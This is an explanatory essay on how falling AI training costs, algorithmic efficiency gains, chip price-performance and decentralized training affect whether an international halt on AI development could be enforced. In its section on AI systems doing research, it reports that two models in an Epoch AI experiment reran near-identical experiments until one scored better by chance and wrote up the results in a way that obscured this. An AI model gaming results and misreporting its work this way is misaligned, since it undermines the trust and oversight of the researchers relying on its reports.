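# Falling costs of frontier AI and the number of actors a halt must bind

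## What a halt limits and what it costs to reach the frontier

A halt on AI development is a binding rule that no one may develop AI beyond a stated limit. The limit, or cap, may be on computation, hardware or the system's abilities. Most proposals for a halt come from people who fear that AI systems more capable than humans would escape human control. They think the rule has to hold everywhere, because one developer who ignored it could build the system that all the others had refrained from building.

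Whether a halt could hold depends partly on how much AI systems cost to build. Few firms can afford to build frontier systems, the most capable that exist at a given time. But matching any particular system gets cheaper in the years after its release. As the cost falls, more firms and states can afford to do it, and a halt would have to bind all of them.

### How developers make a frontier model

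The model behind a product like ChatGPT is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the main training run, called pre-training, the developer feeds the network trillions of tokens (short fragments of text), and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each wrong prediction. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the field, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5×10^26 FLOP.

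Pre-training gives a model broad knowledge but does not make its behavior reliable. Post-training, which covers all later training, makes the model useful and takes more human labor relative to computation. It includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems many times and the algorithm reinforces the successful attempts. The developer then deploys the model to customers, wrapped in scaffolding, which is software that gives it tools, memory or the ability to work in steps. Every answer uses inference compute, the computation that runs a finished model, so the cost of running the model grows with use.

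The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, is one of the few developers that publish what each stage of training uses. Its paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 32 billion weights that took about 56 days to train on up to 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, with 47 days for pre-training and related stages and nine for post-training. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $2.75 million.

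Those 56 days leave out most of the work. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) examined the whole Olmo 3 project, which also produced a smaller model, and found that 82 percent of its 8.34 million chip-hours went to experiments, failed runs and tuning. Commercial developers show a similar pattern. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) put the share of that spending that went to final runs at about 10 percent for OpenAI in 2024, 12 percent for the Chinese firm Z.ai and 23 percent for its rival MiniMax. Developers also have to pay staff. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) attributed 29 to 49 percent of the development cost of four large models, including GPT-4, to research staff and only 2 to 6 percent to energy.

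"The cost of a model" can mean the cost of the final run or of the program behind it, and on Denain and Wu's figures the program costs four to ten times as much as the final run. The gap matters for a halt because a latecomer who already knows which ideas worked might skip much of the exploration. If so, latecomers should use a larger share of their computation for final runs. MiniMax used a larger share but Z.ai did not, so the three firms provide little evidence either way.

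### Three things a halt can limit

A cap on training compute can be enforced before a run starts, because the developer can calculate the run's FLOP in advance and an inspector can refuse it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the fullest draft of a halt, would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. Grok 4 used about 500 times that much. Olmo 3's larger model was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 1.1×10^24 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb (six operations per weight per token), almost exactly the cap. A nonprofit with a few million dollars can therefore already train a model at the proposed cap.

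This cap's weakness is that it limits compute, and researchers keep finding ways to get more ability out of each FLOP. The best model anyone can lawfully train therefore improves every year, even though the limit stays the same. A rule that counted only the main training run would also leave post-training unrestricted.

A cap on capability avoids that drift because it directly limits what people fear. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise defines superintelligence by what a system could plan and do. But nobody can test a model before it exists, and Scher and colleagues concede that the field has no reliable way to predict when a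 dangerous ability will appear. In practice, a capability cap needs a measurable proxy that inspectors can apply before training, usually computation or chips.

The third option is to limit who may hold chips and what they may do with them. Chips are physical objects that a handful of companies make, and controlling them can limit inference as well as training. The draft would ban keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents (chips with the combined computing power of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities.

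A limit on chips slows a violator down but does not cap the total computation they can perform. Sixteen H100s at 35 percent of their peak speed, the upper end of what Denain and Wu assume for pre-training, would need nearly six years to perform 10^24 FLOP, which is a strong deterrent. But if algorithms improve threefold a year for three years, reaching the same ability takes one twenty-seventh of the computation, and the same chips finish in about eleven weeks. This is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better algorithms as well as training and hardware.

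### A falling cost and a rising one

The cost of reaching a fixed capability level, such as that of the best model of 2026, falls over time. In image recognition, for example, training a classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a drop of nearly fourfold a year (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*).

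The frontier keeps moving, and three estimates show that reaching it has become more expensive, though they differ on how quickly. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks only the record-holder and finds a slower rise, roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, or perhaps a doubling each year.

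Both trends arise because a dollar buys more capability than it used to. This lets a small developer reach last year's level, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and lets a large one go beyond this year's, which they call the performance effect. Large developers have chosen to go further. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of these developers, writes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that companies put every gain in efficiency back into making smarter models.

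Amodei wrote his essay in response to people who had confused the two costs. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had reported that the final run of its V3 model took about $5.6 million of chip time, and many people concluded that reaching the frontier had become cheap. Amodei answered that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, at about the cost the existing trend would predict. He was arguing for tighter export controls on chips and had reason to play down the achievement, but whatever one thinks of that policy, the low cost of matching older models is not evidence about the cost of reaching the current frontier.

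Other statements about falling costs concern using models, not developing them. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price customers pay per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold in two years. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimates that the price of achieving a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, but its abstract also notes that much of the progress on those benchmarks came from more expensive models.

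The cost that matters for a halt is the falling cost of reaching a fixed level of capability. A successful halt would stop the frontier from advancing, and the best permitted or existing model would then get cheaper to match or exceed for as long as algorithms and chips improve.

### The cost of a fixed level after t years

Suppose a level of ability costs K0 dollars of computation today. Two yearly factors reduce that sum. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a unit of training compute yields, grows by a factor a, so after t years the same ability needs only 1/a^t of the original FLOP. Hardware price-performance, the FLOP a dollar buys, grows by a factor h, so each remaining FLOP costs 1/h^t of its original price. Multiplying the two gives

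K(t) = K0 / (a·h)^t

With K0 = $100 million, a = 3 and h = 1.35, the cost falls by a factor of a·h = 4.05 each year, or about 66 over three years, to about $1.5 million. The table compares this with a frontier cost that also starts at $100 million but grows 3.5-fold a year.

| Years from now | Cost of the fixed level | Cost of the moving frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
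| 1 | $25 million | $350 million |
| 2 | $6.1 million | $1.2 billion |
| 3 | $1.5 million | $4.3 billion |

These values are illustrative. Several published estimates put a near 3, and Epoch AI puts h at about 1.49, with a lower bound of 1.36. The result is especially sensitive to a. After three years, it is $5.1 million with a = 2 and about $600,000 with a = 4.

The formula also leaves out costs other than computation, such as researchers' salaries, which do not fall by a factor of four each year. It treats a and h as constants, though a halt that closed the largest laboratories or restricted chip production might lower both. It assumes that everyone can use the latest methods, but some of the best are trade secrets.

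### The argument that a halt becomes unenforceable

Some writers conclude from falling costs that a halt would work only for a limited time. Here, a "capable actor" means a firm or state that could reach a stated level of AI capability with the money, chips, staff and knowledge it can obtain.

1. The cost of reaching any fixed capability level falls each year.
2. As the cost falls, the number of capable actors rises.
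3. A halt at that level succeeds only if it binds every capable actor.
4. A halt must therefore bind more actors each year.
5. Beyond some number of actors, no state or coalition can enforce it.
6. After some date, therefore, no one can enforce a halt at that level.

The first premise has the most evidence behind it. The second depends on more than money, since an actor who can afford the computation may lack the chips or the people. The third is open to a supply-side objection. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a short account of the institute's own Scher draft, points out that Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC fabricates them, and ASML alone makes the machines TSMC needs. An authority that controlled those three firms could constrain thousands of capable actors without finding each one. The date in the conclusion depends on the number in the fifth premise, which can't be derived from the formula.

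In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause on the largest training runs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied in a TIME essay, excerpted in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, that the moratorium had to be indefinite and worldwide, with no exception for governments or militaries. He proposed a ceiling on the computation anyone may use to train an AI system, and wanted governments to "move it downward over the coming years" as training algorithms became more efficient. He also wanted them to shut down the large chip clusters, track all sales of the kind of chips used in them, and be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike.

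The moving ceiling answers the first premise, but it has a drawback that is not worked out in the excerpts. If a is 3, the ceiling has to fall to a third of its level every year just to hold ability constant. Within a decade or so, a rule that at first covered a few giant data centers would also cover equipment that universities and small firms own. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, first posted in 2023 and later revised, proposes a milder version in which an international agency could lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms.

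The second premise comes from Pilz and colleagues, who wrote in November 2023 that spreading access to dangerous capabilities would complicate coordination. They recommended overseeing the largest developers, who would meet new dangers first, and preparing for others to catch up. Critics of a pause used the same trends that year to warn of a "compute overhang". *Pause For Thought*, a survey of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that hardware would keep improving during a pause, so developers could train much larger models as soon as it ended. This objection to short pauses applies even if everyone follows the rules. *We're Not Ready*, also from 2023, instead calls a moratorium in the United States alone probably good, even with weak enforcement and nothing to slow chips or algorithms. On that view, an incomplete halt can still be worthwhile, and the third premise is too strict.

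Scher and colleagues (2025) reason that with a threefold yearly gain, the size of chip cluster that inspectors must watch also shrinks threefold a year, until ordinary consumer computers become dangerous and monitoring data centers is no longer enough. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. *The Closing Window* (2026), also from MIRI, adds the spread of hardware and other events that could make restraint "effectively impossible." MIRI's researchers want a halt and cite the closing window as a reason to hurry, but a skeptic could use the same premises to argue against starting one.

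## How better algorithms reduce the computation needed

In the cost formula K(t) = K0 / (a·h)^t, most of the fall in cost comes from a, the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency. Researchers can't observe a directly, and their estimates differ enough to matter for a halt. At the fast end of the best-known estimate, someone could match Grok 4 within the cap that Scher and colleagues propose about three years after its release. If growth is slower, as one interpretation of later experiments suggests, it would take about fifteen years.

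### Where the savings come from

The largest single reduction in computation came from a change in architecture, which is the arrangement of operations inside the network. Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. That year, Google researchers published the transformer, which processes a whole passage at once and connects each token directly to all the earlier ones. Nearly all large language models now use it.

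A mixture-of-experts model, a later refinement, divides part of the network into many blocks, called experts, and a small routing function picks a few of them for each token. The other blocks stay idle for that token, so developers can add weights without a proportional increase in computation.

Other savings come from the training procedure. A better optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights, needs fewer training steps. Developers also learned to split computation better between a bigger network and more text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any increase in computation on the network. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that network and text should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that this correction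 cuts the computation needed to train a large model by a factor of two to four.

Better data also reduces the computation needed, though it is hard to say by how much. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a team that claimed its filtered dataset cut computation tenfold. In the same team's tests, most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another.

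Lower numerical precision, such as 8 bits per number instead of 16, lets a chip perform more operations per second and use less memory, but it does not reduce the number of operations needed. FlashAttention, which reorders the transformer's attention calculation without changing the result, also saves time but not FLOP. Such methods do not affect a cap on FLOP, but they weaken a limit on chips because the same chips can perform more operations in a month.

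### Estimating the yearly gain

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, so lower is better. Loss falls in a regular way as developers add weights and data, and a scaling law describes the pattern:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain no matter how large N and D became. Researchers fit the constants A, B, α and β to results from real models.

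Ho and colleagues added time to this equation by multiplying N and D by factors that grow exponentially with a model's publication date, so a 2022 network counts as larger than a 2015 network of the same size. If effective size grows at a rate g per year and effective data at a rate k, then effective computation grows at a rate g + k, because training takes about 6·N·D operations. Effective computation therefore grows by a factor of a = e^(g+k) each year.

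They fitted the equation to 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, using scores on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They tried about 90 versions of the equation and chose one that did well at predicting models left out of the fit. It implies that the computation needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That makes *a* about 2.7, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. Over three years, the required computation would fall about twentyfold on the central estimate, sixfold at the slow end of the range and 250-fold at the fast end.

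The interval is wide partly because data from before 2017 are sparse and papers reported their results in different ways. A more serious problem is that developers adopted new methods and bigger budgets at the same time, which makes it easy to attribute the effect of one to the other in a statistical fit. Whitfill (2025), whom Gundlach and colleagues cite, argues that correcting for this could shrink the total gain about tenfold. Spread over nine years, this correction would lower a from 2.7 to about 2.1.

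Researchers can avoid some of these problems by retraining models themselves. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in 2020 and found that matching AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019, an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year.

The fit by Ho and colleagues, extrapolated over 2014 to 2023, implies that better algorithms reduced the computation needed by a factor of 22,000. They warn that no comparison in their data shows even half that gain. They also say they lack compelling evidence that modern methods let a very small model match a very large one.

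### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the 22,000-fold gain experimentally. They took a small modern transformer, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the move from the LSTM to the transformer, reduced it 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold, so their effects partly overlap. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts models, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brought the total to about 76-fold.

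The researchers found most of the missing gain when they trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about eightfold at an easy target loss to 29-fold at a harder one. They extrapolated this trend to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, their estimate of the training compute for a notable model in 2023, and got an advantage of 352-fold. Chinchilla scaling, which also matters more for larger models, contributed another 3.7-fold, and everything else contributed 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. Measured in logarithms, the two changes that depend on scale account for 88 percent of the total.

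The extrapolation is long, since their largest transformer had 29 million weights, about a thousandth the size of Olmo 3's larger model. They also concede that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. But the experiments show why using a single value of a can be misleading.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers gain more from new algorithms than small ones. At 10^16 FLOP, a tiny budget, they estimate that a decade of algorithmic progress may have reduced the computation needed only about twentyfold, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to better hardware over ten years. These smaller gains don't protect a halt meant to keep small developers from reaching a fixed capability level, because the saving depends on the capability a developer aims for. A small developer trying to match a strong older model gets the large saving, though it must still pay for the remaining computation.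 Scale dependence therefore widens the gap between the best models of rich and poor developers, but matching last year's best model still gets cheaper.

The measured rate of efficiency growth also depends on which older method is the baseline. If a developer trains ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, their efficiency appears to rise 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs, but it doesn't rise at all compared with ordinary transformers, because they are always about twice as efficient as those.

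Gains during a halt should be measured against the methods developers use on the day it begins, because K0 already includes every earlier gain. Developers have already switched from LSTMs to transformers, so that gain can't recur. Without it, the other gains that Gundlach and colleagues count come to at most 9.6-fold (3.7 times 2.6), or about 1.5-fold a year over the six years from 2017 to 2023. Adding their highest figures for data and tokenization, which they consider very uncertain, raises the yearly rate to about 1.9-fold.

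The table shows, for each of these rates, how many years after Grok 4's 2025 release a training run at the draft agreement's cap of 10^24 FLOP would match Grok 4. Grok 4 used about 500 times the cap, so the number of years is ln 500 / ln a.

| Basis for the rate | a | Years to match Grok 4 under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 6.3 | 3 |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.7 | 6 |
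| Gundlach and colleagues, measured from LSTMs | 2.1 | 8 |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8 | 11 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, without the move to transformers or gains from data | 1.5 | 15 |

These rates describe pre-training up to 2023. Progress in post-training, or another invention as important as the transformer, would shorten the wait. Many writers on halts assume a = 3, which is defensible but higher than both central estimates here. With a = 1.5 and h = 1.35, a level of ability that initially costs $100 million still costs about $12 million after three years, compared with $1.5 million when a = 3.

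### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

DeepSeek-V3 combines several of these methods. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Applying the six-operations rule to the active weights gives about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, which is roughly three times the draft agreement's cap and less than 1 percent of what Grok 4 used.

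*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how the router in DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design picks eight of 256 experts for each token. Using all the network's weights for every token would take 18 times as much computation, but the design is not 18 times as efficient, because a network that used all its weights would also perform better. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate from other studies that mixture-of-experts models in general are about twice as efficient.

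DeepSeek also changed the transformer's attention mechanism to shrink the record of earlier tokens the model keeps in memory by up to 93 percent, which mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run. The company trained the model to predict several upcoming tokens instead of only the next one, which improved its test results. It also did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers.

DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for export to China. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, extending the length of text the model can handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the total of 2.788 million chip-hours would cost $5.576 million.

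The dispute is over what the cost of a final run leaves out. If DeepSeek's final run took 10 to 23 percent of its research computation, as at the firms that Denain and Wu examined, its whole program used between $24 million and $56 million of computation, not counting salaries. Renting chips for a single run is also cheaper than buying them. Buying 2,048 H100s would cost about $64 million, at the price of about $31,000 each that Scher and colleagues' figures imply. When a developer trains on a stronger model's outputs, the cost of the final run also leaves out the cost of that model.

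The larger figures are more relevant to a government that wants to know what it takes to build an organization like DeepSeek. The smaller one, $5.6 million, is more relevant to estimating how many actors a halt must bind, because DeepSeek published its methods. A newcomer will still spend money on failures of its own, so this figure is a minimum.

### How methods reach other developers

Most of the pre-training techniques behind DeepSeek-V3 were developed outside DeepSeek. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 techniques used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, two models that anyone can download. DeepSeek had developed only five of the 17 techniques listed for its model, and the borrowed share may be even larger because developers tend to cite their own work. The catalog includes the transformer from 2017, the AdamW optimizer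 from 2018 and FlashAttention from 2022, all described in publicly available papers.

DeepSeek's own ideas then spread in the same way. Within about six months of DeepSeek's report, the paper on Huawei's CloudMatrix384 explained them in detail and analyzed how well they suited Huawei's hardware.

A catalog built from papers omits the methods that companies keep secret. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not publish many of their training methods, and Barnett notes that their private innovations may need different amounts of computation. Secrecy must slow the spread somewhat, since a rival has to rediscover the idea, hire someone who knows it or obtain it through a leak. It is very hard to measure how much hiring and leaks contribute, because they leave no citations.

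DeepSeek-V3 gives a rough indication of how much secrecy helped American firms in 2024. If Amodei is right that it trailed American models by seven to ten months, the methods those firms kept private gave them a lead of less than a year. This estimate assumes that those methods had not leaked to DeepSeek. The lead could be longer now if firms have become more secretive, or if the benefits of the important ideas appear only in training runs that few can afford.

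A technique may look unimpressive until someone tries it in a large training run, which gives the largest developers an advantage in finding new methods. But once the result is known, a smaller developer can adopt the technique without repeating the search.

### Whether the research would continue under a halt

A halt on large training runs would leave researchers free to look for better algorithms unless it also restricted that research. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that more computation helps these researchers by letting them run more experiments to check their ideas. How much a halt would slow them therefore depends on how much computation they need.

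For each of the 36 techniques, Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, estimated the total FLOP used in the original paper's experiments and recorded the speed of the hardware. The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4×10^19 FLOP, 1/25,000 of the draft agreement's cap, and each model was trained on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 techniques needed almost no computation, many of them because they only rearrange a calculation whose result is already known. Some of these nine still needed many chips. ZeRO, a method for dividing a training run among processors, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

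Barnett then asked how many of the techniques researchers could have developed under various limits on computing power. A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a limit equal to the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. The draft agreement would let anyone keep 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, so researchers could have developed at least about half of these techniques without monitoring.

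These figures probably understate how much computation the research took. They count only published successes, leaving out failed attempts and the later work that showed a technique still helped at larger scale. Among techniques that used significant computation, the FLOP used in experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median technique of 2028 will use about 10^24 FLOP, the same as the cap on a whole training run. But this trend comes from a period when chips were plentiful. Under a halt, researchers would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier, and look for ideas that take little computation to test.

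Gundlach and colleagues expect a stronger effect. They argue that if most gains depend on scale, limits on computation, including those set by regulators, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. The two studies differ partly because Barnett gives every technique the same weight, whereas Gundlach and colleagues find that a couple of techniques produced most of the gain. A halt that allowed half of all techniques could therefore still block the ones that contribute most.

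The transformer's inventors needed little computation, which weakens the hope that a halt would prevent similar inventions. But they could not have seen on a small budget how far the transformer's advantage would grow with more computation. A halt might therefore leave the next such invention unrecognized, but only if it kept experiments very small. Researchers with an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s, running at 35 percent of peak speed, could perform 10^22 FLOP in about three weeks. That is close to the 2023 training budget at which Gundlach and colleagues estimate the transformer's advantage to be 352-fold.

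Limits on computation would therefore probably lower *a* without bringing it close to 1, the value at which progress stops. Barnett reaches a similar conclusion and wants other measures, such as legal restrictions, alongside the limits. If a halt cut *a* from 2.7 to 1.5, a hundredfold reduction in the computation needed would take about eleven years instead of under five.

### AI systems that do the research

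All of these estimates describe research by people. AI systems now do part of this work, and if they come to do most of it, a could rise well above its past values.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most detailed account from inside a company of research done by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. In October 2026 the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved complex code for running finished models. OpenAI still describes humans as central to the work. Success at such tasks also does not by itself mean a gain in *a*,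 because faster coding helps little if researchers then have to wait for chips to test their ideas.

In its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in overall progress, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The model scored above the company's earlier trend, and Google DeepMind credited this to more computation and organizational investment.

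But a month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains (Morris, 2026, *DeepMind: Our AI Models Develop Themselves*). The effect may have grown since the report, but the report deserves more weight for now because it rests on measurements rather than an executive's judgment.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether an AI system can discover a new training method by itself, which neither company had tested. The researchers chose a recent post-training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, then asked two models that had never seen the paper describing it to find something comparable. Each model had 3,000 chip-hours and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after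 an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by reusing older methods. Claude Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups obscured this, so people had to check everything.

Newer models that already knew the technique did better but still did not match the original result. They had trouble both thinking of a new idea and carrying out a known one. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar outcome in two case studies from 2026. Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected the results.

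One technique and two case studies make a small sample, and the models are changing quickly. In November, METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, found that the skills relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). As of late 2026, AI clearly saves researchers time, but the evidence that it has done more than that is weak.

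A halt on training would not by itself stop AI models from helping to improve algorithms, since existing models would keep running unless the rule also limited inference. The experiments would not need large facilities either. Epoch AI gave each model 3,000 chip-hours, which sixteen chips can supply in about eight days. If agents learn to find new methods with that much computation, algorithms could keep improving quickly on clusters small enough to escape inspection, even after the largest laboratories had stopped training.

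## Cheaper chips, rented computing and the existing stock of hardware

The other factor in the cost formula is *h*, the yearly growth in FLOP per dollar. It is smaller than *a*, but researchers know it more precisely because they can look up chip speeds and approximate prices.

### What a dollar and a watt buy

Epoch AI's estimate of 1.49 covers 24 chip models sold from 2023 to 2025 and has a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.36 to 1.66. For each quarter, the researchers divide the performance of all the chips sold by what buyers spent on them:

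performance per dollar = Σ(performance × units sold) / Σ(price × units sold)

Performance here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so doing twice as many operations at half the precision counts as the same performance. Prices are in constant 2025 dollars.

Performance per dollar rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. Three years with one big change of chip generation is a short period from which to project a trend. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* finds that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, which makes *h* about 1.32. The choice between the two rates matters less than the uncertainty in *a*. With *a* = 2.7, a level of ability that costs $100 million today would cost $1.5 million after three years at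 the higher rate and $2.2 million at the lower one.

Chip designers have little room left to gain speed from lower numerical precision, because common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

Epoch AI gives two figures for the growth in chips' energy efficiency, roughly 40 percent a year and a doubling every 2.7 years, or 29 percent a year. The lower figure fits better with Epoch's own example, in which Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020. It is also closer to the 34 percent a year that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found for leading clusters. On either figure, energy efficiency improves about as fast as price-performance, so a dollar's worth of chips draws about as much power as it did years ago. A latecomer aiming at a fixed level of ability therefore needs less electricity each year as well as less money.

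Buyers can face rising prices even while the long-term trend improves. Only three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and in December 2025 an executive at one of them, Micron, described the gap between supply and demand as the largest in 25 years in the industry. Shortages let sellers charge more for the same chip. Epoch AI's index mostly doesn't reflect these price swings because it assigns nearly every chip a single price for its whole time on the market. But a shortage raises the cost of a fixed level of performance only once, unless the shortage keeps getting worse. Newer chips can also cost more while providing more computation per dollar. Nvidia's leading chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but the 2022 chip delivered 17 times as much computation per dollar.

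The price of computing power also depends on the buyer. According to Epoch AI's figures for late 2025, Nvidia's GB300 offered about seven times as much peak performance per dollar as the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American limits on sales to China. Google got about two and a half times as much peak performance per dollar from its own TPU v6e as GB300 buyers did from their chips, because it pays close to the cost of production. The starting cost K0 is therefore lowest for a company that designs its own chips and highest for one that can buy only what export rules allow.

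### Buying, renting and pooling

Owning a frontier data center takes the most capital. In mid-2026, Epoch AI estimated that the largest, Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, had roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, used 1.1 gigawatts of power and cost $35 billion. By November the largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At 35 percent of peak speed, Colossus 2 could repeat Grok 4's training run in about 11 days and reach the draft agreement's cap of 10^24 FLOP in half an hour. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, and governments can easily track computation on that scale.

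Smaller clusters attract less attention. An AI chip draws about 1,000 watts, and cooling and other equipment roughly double that. A cluster of 2,048 chips, like DeepSeek's, therefore needs about 4 megawatts, as much as 4,000 American homes use.

A developer who rents from a cloud provider doesn't need a building or a power supply. At $2 per chip-hour, 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.6 million. An H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025, so buying one becomes cheaper than renting only after about 18 months of continuous use, even without counting electricity. Renting therefore suits anyone who wants to train a single model. But the provider knows how many chips each customer uses and for how long. If the law requires it, the provider can also check who the customer is and refuse service.

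The third way is to combine machines in different places. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates two forms of this. In the first, a large company links several of its own data centers. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works through an example with a dozen sites totaling 10 gigawatts. Linking data centers this way costs as much as any other frontier project, so it doesn't increase the number of capable actors. In the second, small companies and volunteers pool their machines over the internet, and no participant needs much capital.

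The main technical obstacle to pooling is communication. Machines that train a model together normally exchange updates to all its weights after every batch of text. Over ordinary home connections, DeepSeek-V3 would take about 5,000 years to train this way, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Developers have reduced the traffic by letting each machine work alone for longer and by compressing the updates, though this makes training less efficient. Splitting a run among eight groups of machines wastes about a third of the computation, and a simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 groups would need six times as many FLOP as a single data center.

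The largest runs of this kind used between 6×10^22 and 6×10^23 FLOP. The upper figure is roughly a thousandth of Grok 4's total. Their compute has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI considers frontier-scale runs technically feasible but doubts that anyone could gather enough machines this decade. It uses two earlier networks as guides. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, could have performed 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin's mining machines are worth about $30 billion, which would pay for enough AI hardware to perform 3×10^27 FLOP.

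A halt has to keep developers below its cap, which may be far below the frontier. Covenant AI's Templar, the largest active network Epoch AI found in December 2025, ran at an effective 9×10^17 FLOP per second. At that speed it would reach the draft agreement's cap in about 13 days. Enforcement that relied on finding large data centers would miss some runs above the cap. But a project that depends on strangers' machines has to recruit their owners, which makes it hard to keep secret.

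### The chips already sold

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further recently, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations.

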